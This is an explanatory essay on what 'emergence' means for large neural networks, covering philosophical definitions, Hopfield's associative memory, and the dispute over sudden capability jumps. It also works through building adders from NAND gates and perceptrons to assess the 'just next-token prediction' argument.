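# Emergence in large neural networks: what the term means, the logic-gate analogy and its limits, and the dispute over sudden capability jumps

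## What emergence means

In the broadest sense of the word, emergence occurs when a whole system has a property that its parts lack. An ant colony allocates its foragers efficiently though no ant directs them, and trading in a market produces a price that no single trader chose. Philosophers have argued about emergence since at least the 1920s, and since the 1980s researchers have applied the idea to neural networks, the kind of computer program behind today's chatbots. Some people who call a large network emergent mean only that the whole does what no part does. Others mean that it has abilities nobody designed. Since about 2021, many have meant that abilities appear suddenly as networks grow. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another. An explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that confusion over the term has hampered discussion among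 journalists, researchers and members of Congress.

### Neural networks, training and scale

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small, similar steps. Its basic element is called a neuron, after a loose analogy with the brain. A neuron multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds the results, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result becomes an input to other neurons. The weights and some other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and a large network has billions or trillions of them.

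A large language model is a neural network that works on text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and for a whole text it is the average of these values. The loss on a token is about 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave a probability of one in a hundred.

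Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters. These start as random numbers, so the first predictions are worthless. A computer runs the model on a batch of text, uses a method called backpropagation to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps many times. Programmers write this procedure, but they don't write in the facts and rules that the model learns from it, such as CSET's examples that apples grow on trees and that the verb "bring" needs an object.

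Scale is the size of a training effort. Its main components are the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and the amount of computation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single additions or multiplications. The three usually grow together, but they need not. The model Chinchilla, for example, has a quarter as many parameters as the model Gopher but took a similar amount of computation to train, so no single number captures scale (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*). The loss falls smoothly and predictably as scale increases, and researchers call the formulas that describe this fall scaling laws. Scores on particular tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, have often risen much less smoothly, and most of the recent argument about emergence began with that contrast.

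### Anderson and the limits of reconstruction

Much of the machine-learning literature traces its use of "emergence" to *More Is Different*, an essay by the physicist Anderson (1972). Anderson fully accepted what he called the reductionist hypothesis, that all matter, living or not, obeys one small set of fundamental laws. He rejected the constructionist hypothesis, that someone who knows those laws can start from them and rebuild the world. Cell biology obeys the laws of molecular biology, and molecular biology obeys those of chemistry, but he argued that each level needs its own concepts and generalisations, and that finding them takes as much invention as finding the laws of the level below.

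His argument draws on the theory of broken symmetry in physics, and his first example is the ammonia molecule. Chemists draw ammonia as a pyramid with one nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen is negatively charged and the hydrogens positively, so the pyramid has a negative end and a positive end, which physicists call an electric dipole moment. The laws that govern the atoms, however, are the same for left and right, and quantum mechanics implies that any stationary state, meaning one that stays the same over time, must have the same symmetry as the laws. The pyramid lacks that symmetry, so it does not last. The nitrogen tunnels through the triangle of hydrogens and turns the molecule inside out about 30 billion times a second. The stationary state is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its mirror image, which has no dipole moment and so is consistent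 with the symmetry of the laws.

Anderson then considered heavier molecules. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy as ammonia and inverts at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still and does not invert at a measurable rate, though in theory it would do so in a reasonable time. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms and never inverts, and every sugar molecule that a living organism makes spirals the same way. A crystal has so many atoms that no thermal or quantum process could flip it into its mirror state within the age of the universe. The same laws apply throughout this series, but as the atoms become heavier and more numerous, the symmetrical description eventually stops being useful. In a 1991 piece published by the American Institute of Physics, Anderson described broken symmetry as the ability of a large collection of simple objects to abandon its own symmetry and that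 of the forces governing it.

Anderson gives a historical and a mathematical answer to why nobody could have calculated this in advance. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before anyone explained it. And a phase transition, the sharp change from one kind of order to another, can be strictly defined only for an infinitely large system. Three, four or ten particles have no definite shape. To derive the shape of an atomic nucleus from the laws alone, a physicist would have to solve a problem with infinitely many bodies and then apply the solution to a finite nucleus.

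The worked examples in Anderson's essay "More Is Different" concern inanimate matter at or near equilibrium. Anderson allowed that there may be no useful parallel between how complexity arises there and how it arises in biological or cultural systems, beyond the general point that taking a system apart is far easier than predicting it from its parts. Later writers who apply "more is different" to neural networks are drawing an analogy. It may be a good one, but the essay does nothing to establish it.

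### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers have tried to say more exactly what it is that cannot be calculated in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes emergence as a conjunction of dependence and autonomy: the whole depends on its parts, and yet it is in some way independent of them. The two halves pull against each other, and the main positions differ in how much autonomy they grant. (The entry sets artifacts aside as a separate problem. Calculators and neural networks are both artifacts, so neither falls squarely within the debate that it surveys.)

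*Varieties of Emergence*, a workshop text by Chalmers (2002), calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He repeats the definition in his chapter *Strong and weak emergence* (2006). If strong emergence exists, physics is incomplete and needs extra laws to connect the levels. Chalmers believes consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. He thinks chemistry, biology and economics are deducible, at least by a being with unlimited calculating power who had all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness.

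In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Bedau thought that science did not need the strong notion of emergence. He criticized the philosopher Timothy O'Connor's version, in which an emergent property acts on the parts directly rather than through their activity. Bedau granted that this is logically possible but found it "uncomfortably like magic", and he noted that its defenders kept citing the same few papers, then about 25 years old, as their scientific evidence. He proposed a more modest definition for systems made of small-scale parts whose states change from moment to moment according to a rule. A large-scale state of such a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the external conditions, including the starting arrangement, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule repeatedly to see whether the state appears.

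Bedau illustrates this with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell stays alive only if it has two or three living neighbours. The consequences of this simple rule are hard to predict. One pattern of five cells, the glider, travels diagonally across the grid. Another, the R pentomino, also starts with five cells but grows into a large, irregular, changing mass that throws off gliders. As far as anyone knows, Bedau writes, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to let the game run. He insists that even a being with unlimited computing speed would have to simulate it, because no shorter derivation exists, so the difficulty does not come from human ignorance.

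For Chalmers, by contrast, a phenomenon is weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles of the lower level, so whether it is emergent depends on the observer. He accepts this and calls emergence a psychological property. A phenomenon can therefore meet one definition and not the other. If someone proved that a pattern in the Game of Life must grow forever, its growth would no longer be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, even if the result astonished everyone. Some philosophers doubt that Bedau's own definition avoids depending on the observer. *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, a paper that defends a metaphysical reading of his account, reports the objection of the philosopher Jessica Wilson and others that "not derivable except by simulation" can only describe what we are able to know.

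Strong emergence does not apply to a language model that adds correctly. A clerk with enough time and paper could compute the model's answer to 347 + 215 from its parameters by multiplying and adding, and that calculation would fully account for the answer. CSET accordingly sets strong emergence aside as inapplicable to deep learning, the field that trains such networks. Weak emergence is harder to decide. One way to establish that the model adds all three-digit numbers correctly is to run it on all 810,000 ordered pairs. If someone found a mechanism in the parameters that handles digits and carries, and proved that it always works, the proof would establish the ability without those runs, and the ability would no longer be weakly emergent on Bedau's definition. Whether the ability is weakly emergent therefore depends on how the model works internally, which a test score does not show.

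Chalmers also asked why some computing systems strike people as emergent and others do not. If emergence meant only that a whole has a property none of its parts has, then filing cabinets and packs of cards would have emergent properties, and so would the XOR gate, a small logic element that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A program in COBOL, an old business programming language, does complicated things with simple circuit operations, yet it feels much less emergent than a neural network. Chalmers attributed the difference to how the operations are arranged. The COBOL programmer has put all the complexity into the arrangement, so "you only get out what you put in". In the network, both the parts and their arrangement are simple, at least as far as the designer is concerned. He ended with two definitions of emergence, which he was willing to combine. The first is interesting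 high-level function that comes from simple mechanisms in simple combinations, and the second is the appearance of interesting properties that were not among the designer's goals. Much of this goes back to notes he wrote as a graduate student in 1990, when networks were tiny. It is now far from obvious whether the arrangement inside a large trained network is simple.

### Hopfield's collective computation

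The claim that neural networks in particular compute by emergence is older than either of these philosophical papers. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, began with the same contrast between engineering and evolution. Engineers build computers by using their understanding of small electronic circuits to plan larger ones. Brains evolved without a plan, so Hopfield asked whether some of their computing power might arise spontaneously from the interaction of many simple neurons, as magnetism arises from the interaction of many atoms.

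His model has *N* neurons, each with a state *V* that is either 0 or 1. Neuron *j* influences neuron *i* through a connection of strength *T*ᵢⱼ. At random moments each neuron adds up the influences on it, Σ *T*ᵢⱼ*V*ⱼ, and switches to 1 if the sum is above a threshold and to 0 if it is below. To store a set of patterns, Hopfield set the connections by the rule

*T*ᵢⱼ = Σₛ (2*V*ᵢˢ − 1)(2*V*ⱼˢ − 1),

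where *s* runs over the patterns. Each pattern thus strengthens the link between two neurons that agree in it and weakens the link between two that differ. When the connections are symmetric (*T*ᵢⱼ = *T*ⱼᵢ) and the thresholds are zero, the quantity

*E* = −½ Σ *T*ᵢⱼ*V*ᵢ*V*ⱼ

can never rise when a neuron switches. The network therefore runs downhill until it reaches a state in which no neuron has reason to switch, and the stored patterns are, for the most part, such states. Start the network near one of them and it settles into it. This is what Hopfield called a content-addressable memory: given a fragment of a bibliographic reference, even one with the author's name misspelt, it would return the whole reference.

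Hopfield tested this with simulations of 30 and 100 neurons. With five patterns in 100 neurons, the stored patterns were almost always stable. With 15, about half drifted to states with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended up in quite different states. He put the practical capacity at about 0.15 *N* patterns for *N* neurons. With 30 neurons and five patterns, a starting state that differed from the nearest memory in five places or fewer led back to that memory more than 90 per cent of the time. The network still worked after crude changes to the model, such as reducing every connection to its sign, plus or minus one, which made its capacity somewhat smaller.

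No single neuron in a Hopfield network holds a memory, and no part of the wiring is dedicated to correcting errors. The ability to complete patterns and correct errors is collective in that sense, and Hopfield stressed that it comes "from simple properties of many cells rather than circuitry". The patterns themselves do not emerge this way, because the storage rule writes each one into the connections. The distinction between what emerges and what is put in becomes important for language models, where training puts in vastly more.

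### Usages in machine learning

The term has three newer uses, and CSET's is the broadest. It counts every ability and internal property of a trained deep learning network as emergent, because developers design only the network's simple structure and the training algorithm. CSET's explainer borrows a phrase to describe a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed". A car, by contrast, is modular, so people who understand its parts can explain the whole, and a mechanic can swap a part with predictable results. Most software is similar, and computer scientists tend to associate emergence there with bugs.

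Calling an ability emergent in CSET's sense isn't a finding, because emergence of this kind follows from the way people make neural networks. It doesn't imply that the ability came suddenly or that nobody foresaw it. The premise that developers don't design these abilities is also open to doubt. Developers choose the loss and the training text, and a model can't predict text full of correct sums very well without getting sums right. They arguably selected for addition without intending to, and left only the model's method of adding undesigned. CSET's usage is therefore safest when it describes a model's methods rather than its abilities.

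In a second usage, emergence means qualitative change that arises from quantitative increases in scale. Steinhardt (2022) used the word this way in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, taking Anderson's title as his starting point, and kept "phase transition" for cases in which the change is sharp. Uranium is a sharp case, because a small amount does nothing special but a large amount, packed densely enough, sustains a nuclear reaction. Specialisation of labour emerges gradually. Nearly everyone in a small, scattered population must farm or hunt, but as the population becomes larger and denser, many people can specialise in other work. On these definitions an ability can emerge slowly, which many later participants in the debate would regard as a contradiction.

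Steinhardt had earlier given a slightly different version. Stanford CRFM's *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021) describes qualitative changes that arise "from varying a quantitative parameter", and one of its examples is ice melting as the temperature rises. The parameter in that example is temperature, not scale. A pond freezes without gaining molecules, so its freezing counts as emergent under the 2021 wording. It counts under the 2022 wording only if one compares the pond with a handful of molecules, which cannot freeze in any strict sense. People who compare language models to freezing water tend to make the small mistake of switching between the two wordings.

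Most of the later dispute concerns an even narrower definition. Wei and colleagues adapted Steinhardt's general definition of emergence, then defined an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models" but is present in larger ones. They added that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. As scale increases, performance typically stays near the level of random guessing until the model reaches some threshold, then rises well above that level. They did not consider the threshold fixed, since better training data, for example, could lower it.

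The definition is broader than intended. CSET observes that it mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's claims depend on both. For example, professional basketball players have abilities they lacked at age five, but they developed them gradually. The definition also doesn't specify when an ability counts as "present". If presence means scoring above chance on a certain test, then scoring the test differently may change whether a model has the ability, and much of the later dispute is about this.

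### Emergence as a compressed description

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, approach emergence from complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, and they think that most of the usage just described misses the point. For them the mark of emergence is coarse-graining, which means replacing a huge number of microscopic variables with a few that still predict what the system will do. Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be abrupt or surprising. Their standard example is a fluid. One can follow the position and momentum of every molecule, or one can predict the flow from a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. The bulk description is shorter and makes the microscopic details irrelevant to the prediction.

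They list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

1. Scaling: as generic components are added, a new internal organisation arises that allows a new and simpler description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and the new organisation again allows a new description.
3. Compression: the system itself uses compressed internal representations, and does better for it.
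4. Novel bases: the system arrives at a new internal "alphabet", a small set of elements in which it can encode the regularities of its world.
5. Generalisation: what the system acquired on one task serves it on others.

The first two conditions come from physics. In both, the jump or growth counts only because a new description comes with it, so a sharply rising curve alone satisfies neither.

Krakauer and colleagues then separate two kinds of system. In physics and chemistry, complex structure comes from simple elements that interact by simple rules, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. For example, quartz becomes piezoelectric, meaning that it produces a voltage under pressure, when enough silicon and oxygen atoms bond in the right way, without any design or selection for that property. Organisms, brains, economies and language models instead take in large amounts of structured information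 from a complicated environment, and adaptation adjusts their components one by one. Emergence is still possible in these "knowledge-in" systems, and the paper's examples include the flocking of birds and the stripes that form when chemicals diffuse at different rates. But claiming it requires stronger evidence, because there is always the alternative explanation that the environment put the ability there piece by piece. Such a claim has to describe both the local mechanism and the global property, and good performance shows only the global property.

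Their list of knowledge-in cases includes Hopfield-style content-addressable memory, though Hopfield presented it in the language of magnets and spontaneous order. Both descriptions are partly right, because the patterns come from outside the system and its dynamics complete them. This suggests that some systems combine both kinds of emergence.

Much of the language-model literature falls short of this standard. Most of the roughly 100 papers in a 2025 survey by Berti and colleagues equate emergence with a discontinuous rise in ability. Others use the word for any ability that nobody explicitly trained. Krakauer and colleagues argue that few of the features people cite have "much, if anything to do with any technical sense of the word emergence", and that learning, inference and compression describe them well enough. Nobody calls it emergence when a computer program fails until the programmer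 adds the last loop and then works perfectly, even though its performance jumps.

Krakauer and colleagues do not rule out emergence in neural networks. Double descent is a pattern in which the loss on unseen data falls, rises and falls again as models get larger. They reject this pattern alone as evidence of emergence, since ordinary linear regression can produce it too. But they accept a result by Guth and Ménard, then still in preparation, that the peak of the curve in one image-processing network coincides with a qualitative change in the statistics of its weights, because this shows an internal reorganisation accompanying the outward change. Another candidate, unrelated to scale, is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, in which researchers found a representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues are more guarded about this case because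 a later study described the representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and because they see only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose moves.

Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that engineered devices give their account some trouble, because every working machine screens off microscopic detail. The user of a calculator can predict its display from the rules of arithmetic without thinking about voltages, which is an excellent coarse-graining. Krakauer and colleagues say that people rarely call such systems emergent, because designers aimed at the behaviour. This makes a definition that was otherwise about a system's description depend on its history too. It also makes training an awkward case. They group "designed or trained" systems together when the behaviour was the target, but a language model that learns addition was trained only to predict text, some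 of which contained addition.

One reply to the complaint about usage is that a field may give a word an operational meaning, one that tells people what to measure, even if physicists use the word differently. Wei and colleagues conceded that emergence "can be reasonably interpreted in many different ways" before they chose their own definition, which anyone with the scores of a series of models can apply. The coarse-graining test, by contrast, requires an understanding of a model's internals that researchers do not yet have for most large models. Krakauer and colleagues also say that no single definition is accepted, which weakens any charge that others misuse the word. CSET remarks that the newer usage is the one "that has stuck".

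This argument justifies using the vocabulary, but not drawing conclusions from it that go beyond the operational definition. Wei and colleagues root their definition in Anderson's essay and call the typical curve a phase transition. A reader who knows what those words mean in physics will suppose that the network has reorganised itself internally at the threshold. That claim is not part of the operational definition, and the scores cannot establish it. Popular accounts go further. CSET cites a *60 Minutes* voiceover claiming that some AI systems "are teaching themselves skills", which is not part of any scientific definition of emergence.

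The table applies each sense to the same three cases. The calculator is an ordinary electronic one, built from logic gates according to a plan, and the language model adds three-digit numbers correctly.

| Sense of "emergent" | Water freezing | Pocket calculator | Language model that can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| New behaviour in large aggregates that the laws alone do not let us reconstruct (Anderson) | Yes. The crystal has less symmetry than the laws, and the transition is strictly sharp only for an infinite system | No. Engineers built the whole from knowledge of the parts | By analogy only |
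| Weak: derivable only by simulation (Bedau) | Depends on whether a theory of freezing can replace the simulation | No. The design shows that every sum comes out right | Open until someone finds, or rules out, a shorter derivation from the parameters |
| Weak: unexpected given the lower-level principles (Chalmers) | Yes, for someone who knows only how single molecules behave | No, for anyone who has seen the design | Yes, for someone who knows only the network's structure and training rule |
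| Strong: not deducible even in principle (Chalmers) | No | No | No |
| Collective computation without planned circuitry (Hopfield) | Collective, but not a computation | No | Partly. Nobody planned the circuitry, but training adjusted every connection |
| Ability that nobody designed (CSET) | Not an ability | No | Yes |
| Qualitative change from quantitative growth (Steinhardt) | Yes if the quantity may be temperature; if it must be scale, only by comparison with a few molecules | No. More gates help only if someone wires them to a plan | Yes, if growth brought the ability; a phase transition only if it came sharply |
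| Absent in smaller models, present in larger ones (Wei and colleagues) | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes, if smaller models of the same kind cannot add |
| Compressed description that still predicts (Krakauer and colleagues) | Yes, knowledge-out | The description exists, but people do not call it emergent because designers aimed at it | Not established by test scores; it would be knowledge-in, and requires evidence from inside the network |

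## Building any computation from NAND gates

A pocket calculator can add, though none of its components can. Engineers could build all of its arithmetic circuits from a single kind of component, the NAND gate. People who think a neural network can do more than its trivial parts often cite such machines. The strength of the comparison depends on how the gates together produce the calculator's ability to add.

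### From one gate to an adder

A logic gate is an electronic element whose inputs and output are bits, each either 0 or 1. A NAND gate (short for "not and") has two inputs and outputs 0 only when both are 1.

| A | B | A NAND B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The other common gates can be built from NAND gates. If the same signal A goes to both inputs of a NAND gate, the output is the opposite of A, which makes a NOT gate. AND takes two NAND gates, with the second used as a NOT to reverse the output of the first. OR, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, takes three. Two of them reverse A and B, and the third takes the reversed signals as its inputs. The third gate outputs 0 only when both reversed signals are 1, which means A and B are both 0.

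XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1, and it takes four NAND gates. The first computes P = A NAND B. The next two compute Q = A NAND P and R = B NAND P, and the last computes Q NAND R.

| A | B | P = A NAND B | Q = A NAND P | R = B NAND P | Q NAND R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

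When the inputs differ, P is 1 and exactly one of Q and R is 0, so the output is 1. When the inputs are equal, Q and R are both 1, so the output is 0.

Adding one gate to the XOR circuit lets it add two bits. In binary, 1 + 1 is 10, so the sum has a right-hand digit, which is A XOR B, and a carry, which is A AND B. The XOR circuit already computes P, the opposite of the carry, so a fifth gate that inverts P produces the carry. Engineers call this five-gate circuit a half adder.

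To add longer numbers, each column must also take in the carry from the column to its right. A full adder therefore adds three bits, A, B and the incoming carry C. Four NAND gates compute H = A XOR B, and four more compute H XOR C, which is the digit to write down. The outgoing carry is 1 if A and B are both 1, or if H and C are both 1. The first gates of the two XORs already compute A NAND B and H NAND C, each of which is 0 only when the matching condition holds. A ninth NAND gate combines these two signals into the outgoing carry, since it outputs 1 if either is 0.

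Eight full adders in a row, 72 gates in all, add two 8-bit numbers. Each passes its carry to the next, and the first receives a carry of 0. Here is 91 + 58 = 149:

| Place value | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 58 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Incoming carry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

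Nobody has to try all 65,536 pairs of inputs to know that this always works. It is enough to check the eight possible inputs of one full adder and confirm that in column *i*

*a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ = 2*c*ᵢ₊₁ + *s*ᵢ,

where *c*ᵢ is the incoming carry, *c*ᵢ₊₁ the outgoing one and *s*ᵢ the digit of the sum. Multiply each column's equation by its place value 2ⁱ and add up all eight. Every carry between two columns then appears once on each side with the same coefficient, and cancels. What remains is *a* + *b* = *s* + 256*c*₈, so the sum is right, with the last carry serving as a ninth digit. The same proof covers an adder of any length.

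In their textbook chapter *Boolean Arithmetic*, Nisan and Schocken present this hierarchy of half adder, full adder and multi-bit adder. They point out that the same hardware can subtract, because *x* − *y* is *x* + (−*y*). The usual way to make −*y* is to flip every bit of *y* and add 1. For 91 − 58, flipping the bits of 58 gives 197, adding 1 gives 198, and 91 + 198 is 289. The adder outputs only eight bits, which drops the 256 and leaves 33. To subtract this way, the 72-gate adder needs only eight NOT gates and an initial carry of 1.

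### Functional completeness

NAND gates alone are enough to compute addition and every other Boolean function, meaning any rule that assigns an output bit to every combination of input bits. Logicians call this property functional completeness.

The proof is a recipe that works on any truth table, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sheffer Stroke* sets out its main step. Find the rows in which the output is 1. For each of them, join all the inputs with AND, putting NOT in front of every input that is 0 in that row. Then join the resulting expressions with OR. The outgoing carry of a full adder, for example, is 1 in four of its eight rows, and the recipe gives

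(NOT A AND B AND C) OR (A AND NOT B AND C) OR (A AND B AND NOT C) OR (A AND B AND C).

If no row has output 1, the expression A AND NOT A works. Since we can build NOT, AND and OR from NAND gates, we can also build any expression the recipe produces.

Logicians usually credit the result to Sheffer's *A set of five independent postulates for Boolean algebras* (1913), but a surviving fragment shows that Charles Sanders Peirce had found it by 1880. Sheffer used NOR, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0. Whitehead and Russell praised the discovery in the second edition of *Principia Mathematica* but used NAND, which became known as the "Sheffer stroke". Either gate alone is enough to build any Boolean function, and no other two-input gate is. Engineers built the Apollo Guidance Computer entirely from NOR gates, about 5,600 of them in the later versions.

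Some sets of gates can't build every computation. AND and OR both output 0 when all their inputs are 0, and so does any circuit built only from them. No number of AND and OR gates can therefore make a NOT gate, which outputs 1 when its input is 0. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such properties "hereditary" and reports that the logician Emil Post explained that NAND is complete because it has none of them. So a whole can do far more than its parts, but only if the parts share no limitation that carries over to everything built from them.

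The recipe also doesn't guarantee a small circuit. The truth table for a function of *n* inputs has 2ⁿ rows, and the textbook chapter *Building Logic from Neurons* warns that the recipe may need a separate unit for each row, which means over a million units for 20 inputs and over a billion for 30. An 8-bit adder has 16 inputs, and each digit of its sum is 1 in exactly half of the 65,536 rows. The recipe would therefore need 32,768 terms for one digit, whereas the carry chain produces all the digits with 72 gates. The carry chain is smaller because its design uses knowledge of how addition works, which the recipe ignores.

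A computer also needs memory, which gates can supply if their outputs loop back. Two NAND gates can store one bit if the output of each connects to an input of the other. While both of the remaining inputs are 1, each gate outputs the opposite of the other, and the pair stays in whichever of its two states it is in. A brief 0 on one of the remaining inputs sets the bit, and a brief 0 on the other clears it. With enough adders, memory cells and control logic, an engineer can build a machine that runs stored programs and can carry out any computation that fits in its memory.

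### A neuron as a gate

Artificial neurons can do all of this too, because a single neuron can be a NAND gate. The physicist Michael Nielsen works through the example in a textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Perceptrons*. A perceptron is an early kind of artificial neuron. It adds a constant called the bias to the weighted sum of its inputs, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Give it two inputs, each with weight −2, and a bias of 3:

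| Inputs | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 | 0 |

This is the NAND table. Nielsen then replaces every gate of a half adder with such a neuron. The fifth gate takes the same signal twice, so its two connections merge into one with weight −4. Neurons that turn negative totals into zero can also form a NAND gate with only a small change. One neuron computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, so its output is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, and the next layer subtracts that output from 1.

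A network can also compute functions that no single perceptron can. XOR is the standard example. To compute it, a perceptron with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and bias *b* would need *b* ≤ 0 to stay off for the inputs 0, 0. It would need *w*₁ + *b* > 0 and *w*₂ + *b* > 0 to switch on when one input is active, and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0 to stay off when both are. Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Since *b* is not positive, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* must also be above zero, which contradicts the last condition. Four perceptrons wired like the four NAND gates above can compute XOR.

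In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) treated a neuron as a unit that either fires or does not. It fires when enough excitatory inputs are active, unless an inhibitory input blocks it. They proved that the behaviour of any network without loops can be described in propositional logic, and conversely that for any logical expression that is false when all its parts are false, a network exists that behaves as the expression says. The restriction is needed because a neuron in their model cannot fire without excitation. NAND violates it by outputting 1 for two zeros, so a McCulloch–Pitts network can compute NAND only with a neuron that is always active. The perceptron's bias serves the same purpose. McCulloch and Pitts also stated, without giving the proof, that a network with a tape to read and write can compute exactly the same numbers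 as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

Nielsen found this universality reassuring because it means networks of perceptrons can be as powerful as any other computing device, but disappointing because it makes perceptrons seem "merely a new type of NAND gate". He answered that learning algorithms can tune the weights and biases automatically, so nobody has to lay out a logic circuit by hand, and a network can learn to solve problems for which a conventional circuit would be extremely difficult to design.

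Unlike a NAND gate, the example neuron has parameters that can be tuned to change what it computes. With both weights at −2, it computes NAND for any bias above 2 and up to 4. With a bias of 1 it computes NOR, and with a bias of 5 it always outputs 1.

Still, training is not unique to neurons. In a 1948 report, Alan Turing described machines made of randomly connected two-state units, each working as a NAND gate. He proposed to organise them through "appropriate interference, mimicking education", which would open some connections and close others. So Nielsen's contrast is between adjustable and fixed parts. Neurons have the practical advantage that their weights can change by small amounts, which is how backpropagation trains them. However, backpropagation also needs neurons whose outputs change gradually, and a perceptron's output jumps. McCulloch and Pitts knew about learning too, but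 treated it as a complication they could remove on paper by substituting an equivalent network with fixed connections.

### "It is just next-token prediction"

People usually make the comparison with gates in reply to a dismissal of language models. Turner (2026), in *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think*, collected several such dismissals from social media, including "fancy autocomplete" and "just next-token prediction". Others say "just matrix multiplication", after the operation that applies many weights to many inputs at once. Turner concedes that these descriptions are not entirely wrong about the mechanism. But by the same standard a person is a wet bag of atoms, an accurate description that tells us nothing we want to know about people. Following Anderson, Turner holds that the patterns that interest us exist at a higher level and need their own vocabulary.

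Gates make this reply clearer, because everyone agrees about what a calculator does and how. A computer made of NAND gates can run a chess program or a weather forecast, even though its parts are simpler than neurons. It is a counterexample to the premise that a system whose parts are all simple can do nothing complicated. Without that premise, it doesn't follow that a language model can do only simple things because every step inside it is simple. A NAND computer could also run the language model, since the chips that perform the model's multiplications are logic circuits full of adders.

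That refutes the premise as a general rule, but some limitations do pass from parts to whole, as the AND and OR gates showed. If a network really were "just matrix multiplication", a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a chain of matrix multiplications is equivalent to a single one. Such a network could not even compute XOR. If it outputs 0 for two zeros and 1 for either input alone, it must output 2 for both together, where XOR requires 0. Real networks avoid this limit because a non-linear function, which the slogan leaves out, follows the multiplications in each layer. Anyone who wants to argue from a model's parts to a limit on the model therefore has to identify a limitation that remains when the parts are combined, and none of the slogans includes one.

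The complaint that a model is "just next-token prediction" is a different one, and the gate analogy is not a direct answer to it, because a model's individual parts don't predict tokens. The phrase correctly describes the form of a model's output and the objective for most of its training. The journalist Kelsey Piper had pointed out that developers also train models in other ways, and commenters had objected that these are extra layers on a machine that basically predicts tokens. In a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that this objection confuses the process that shaped a system with the procedure the system follows. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem is not thinking about either. He adds that, according to a prominent theory in neuroscience, the brain itself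 learns by predicting its next sensory input.

Alexander's concrete evidence comes from researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, who studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This is literally next-token prediction, since a line break is a token. They found that the model represents its position in the line as a point on a helical curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating such curves. The result covers one narrow task and rules out only the crudest picture of what happens inside the model, in which it looks up which token usually follows the last one. Alexander's wider claim, that the inside of a model "probably looks like a world-model", needs more evidence. The point about levels doesn't depend on that claim or on the theory about the brain.

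So the simplicity of a language model's parts gives us no reason to affirm or deny that it reasons or understands. A chess computer and a microwave oven's timer are made of the same type of gate, and "just NAND gates" describes both equally well. Turner's comparison with people is persuasive because we already know, on other grounds, that people think. We know that a calculator adds from its wiring. To find out whether a language model reasons or understands, someone has to test it or examine its insides.

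Most arrangements of simple parts do nothing useful. If each of four NAND gates can take its inputs from A, B and the outputs of earlier gates, there are 3 × 6 × 10 × 15 = 2,700 ways to wire them. The last gate computes XOR in only two of these, which differ only in the order of Q and R. With 72 gates there are vastly more wirings, and hardly any of them perform addition. Functional completeness guarantees that a wiring exists for any given computation, but that is no reason to think a particular box of gates is wired that way. Similarly, the existence of weights that would let a network perform a task is no reason to think a particular network has them.

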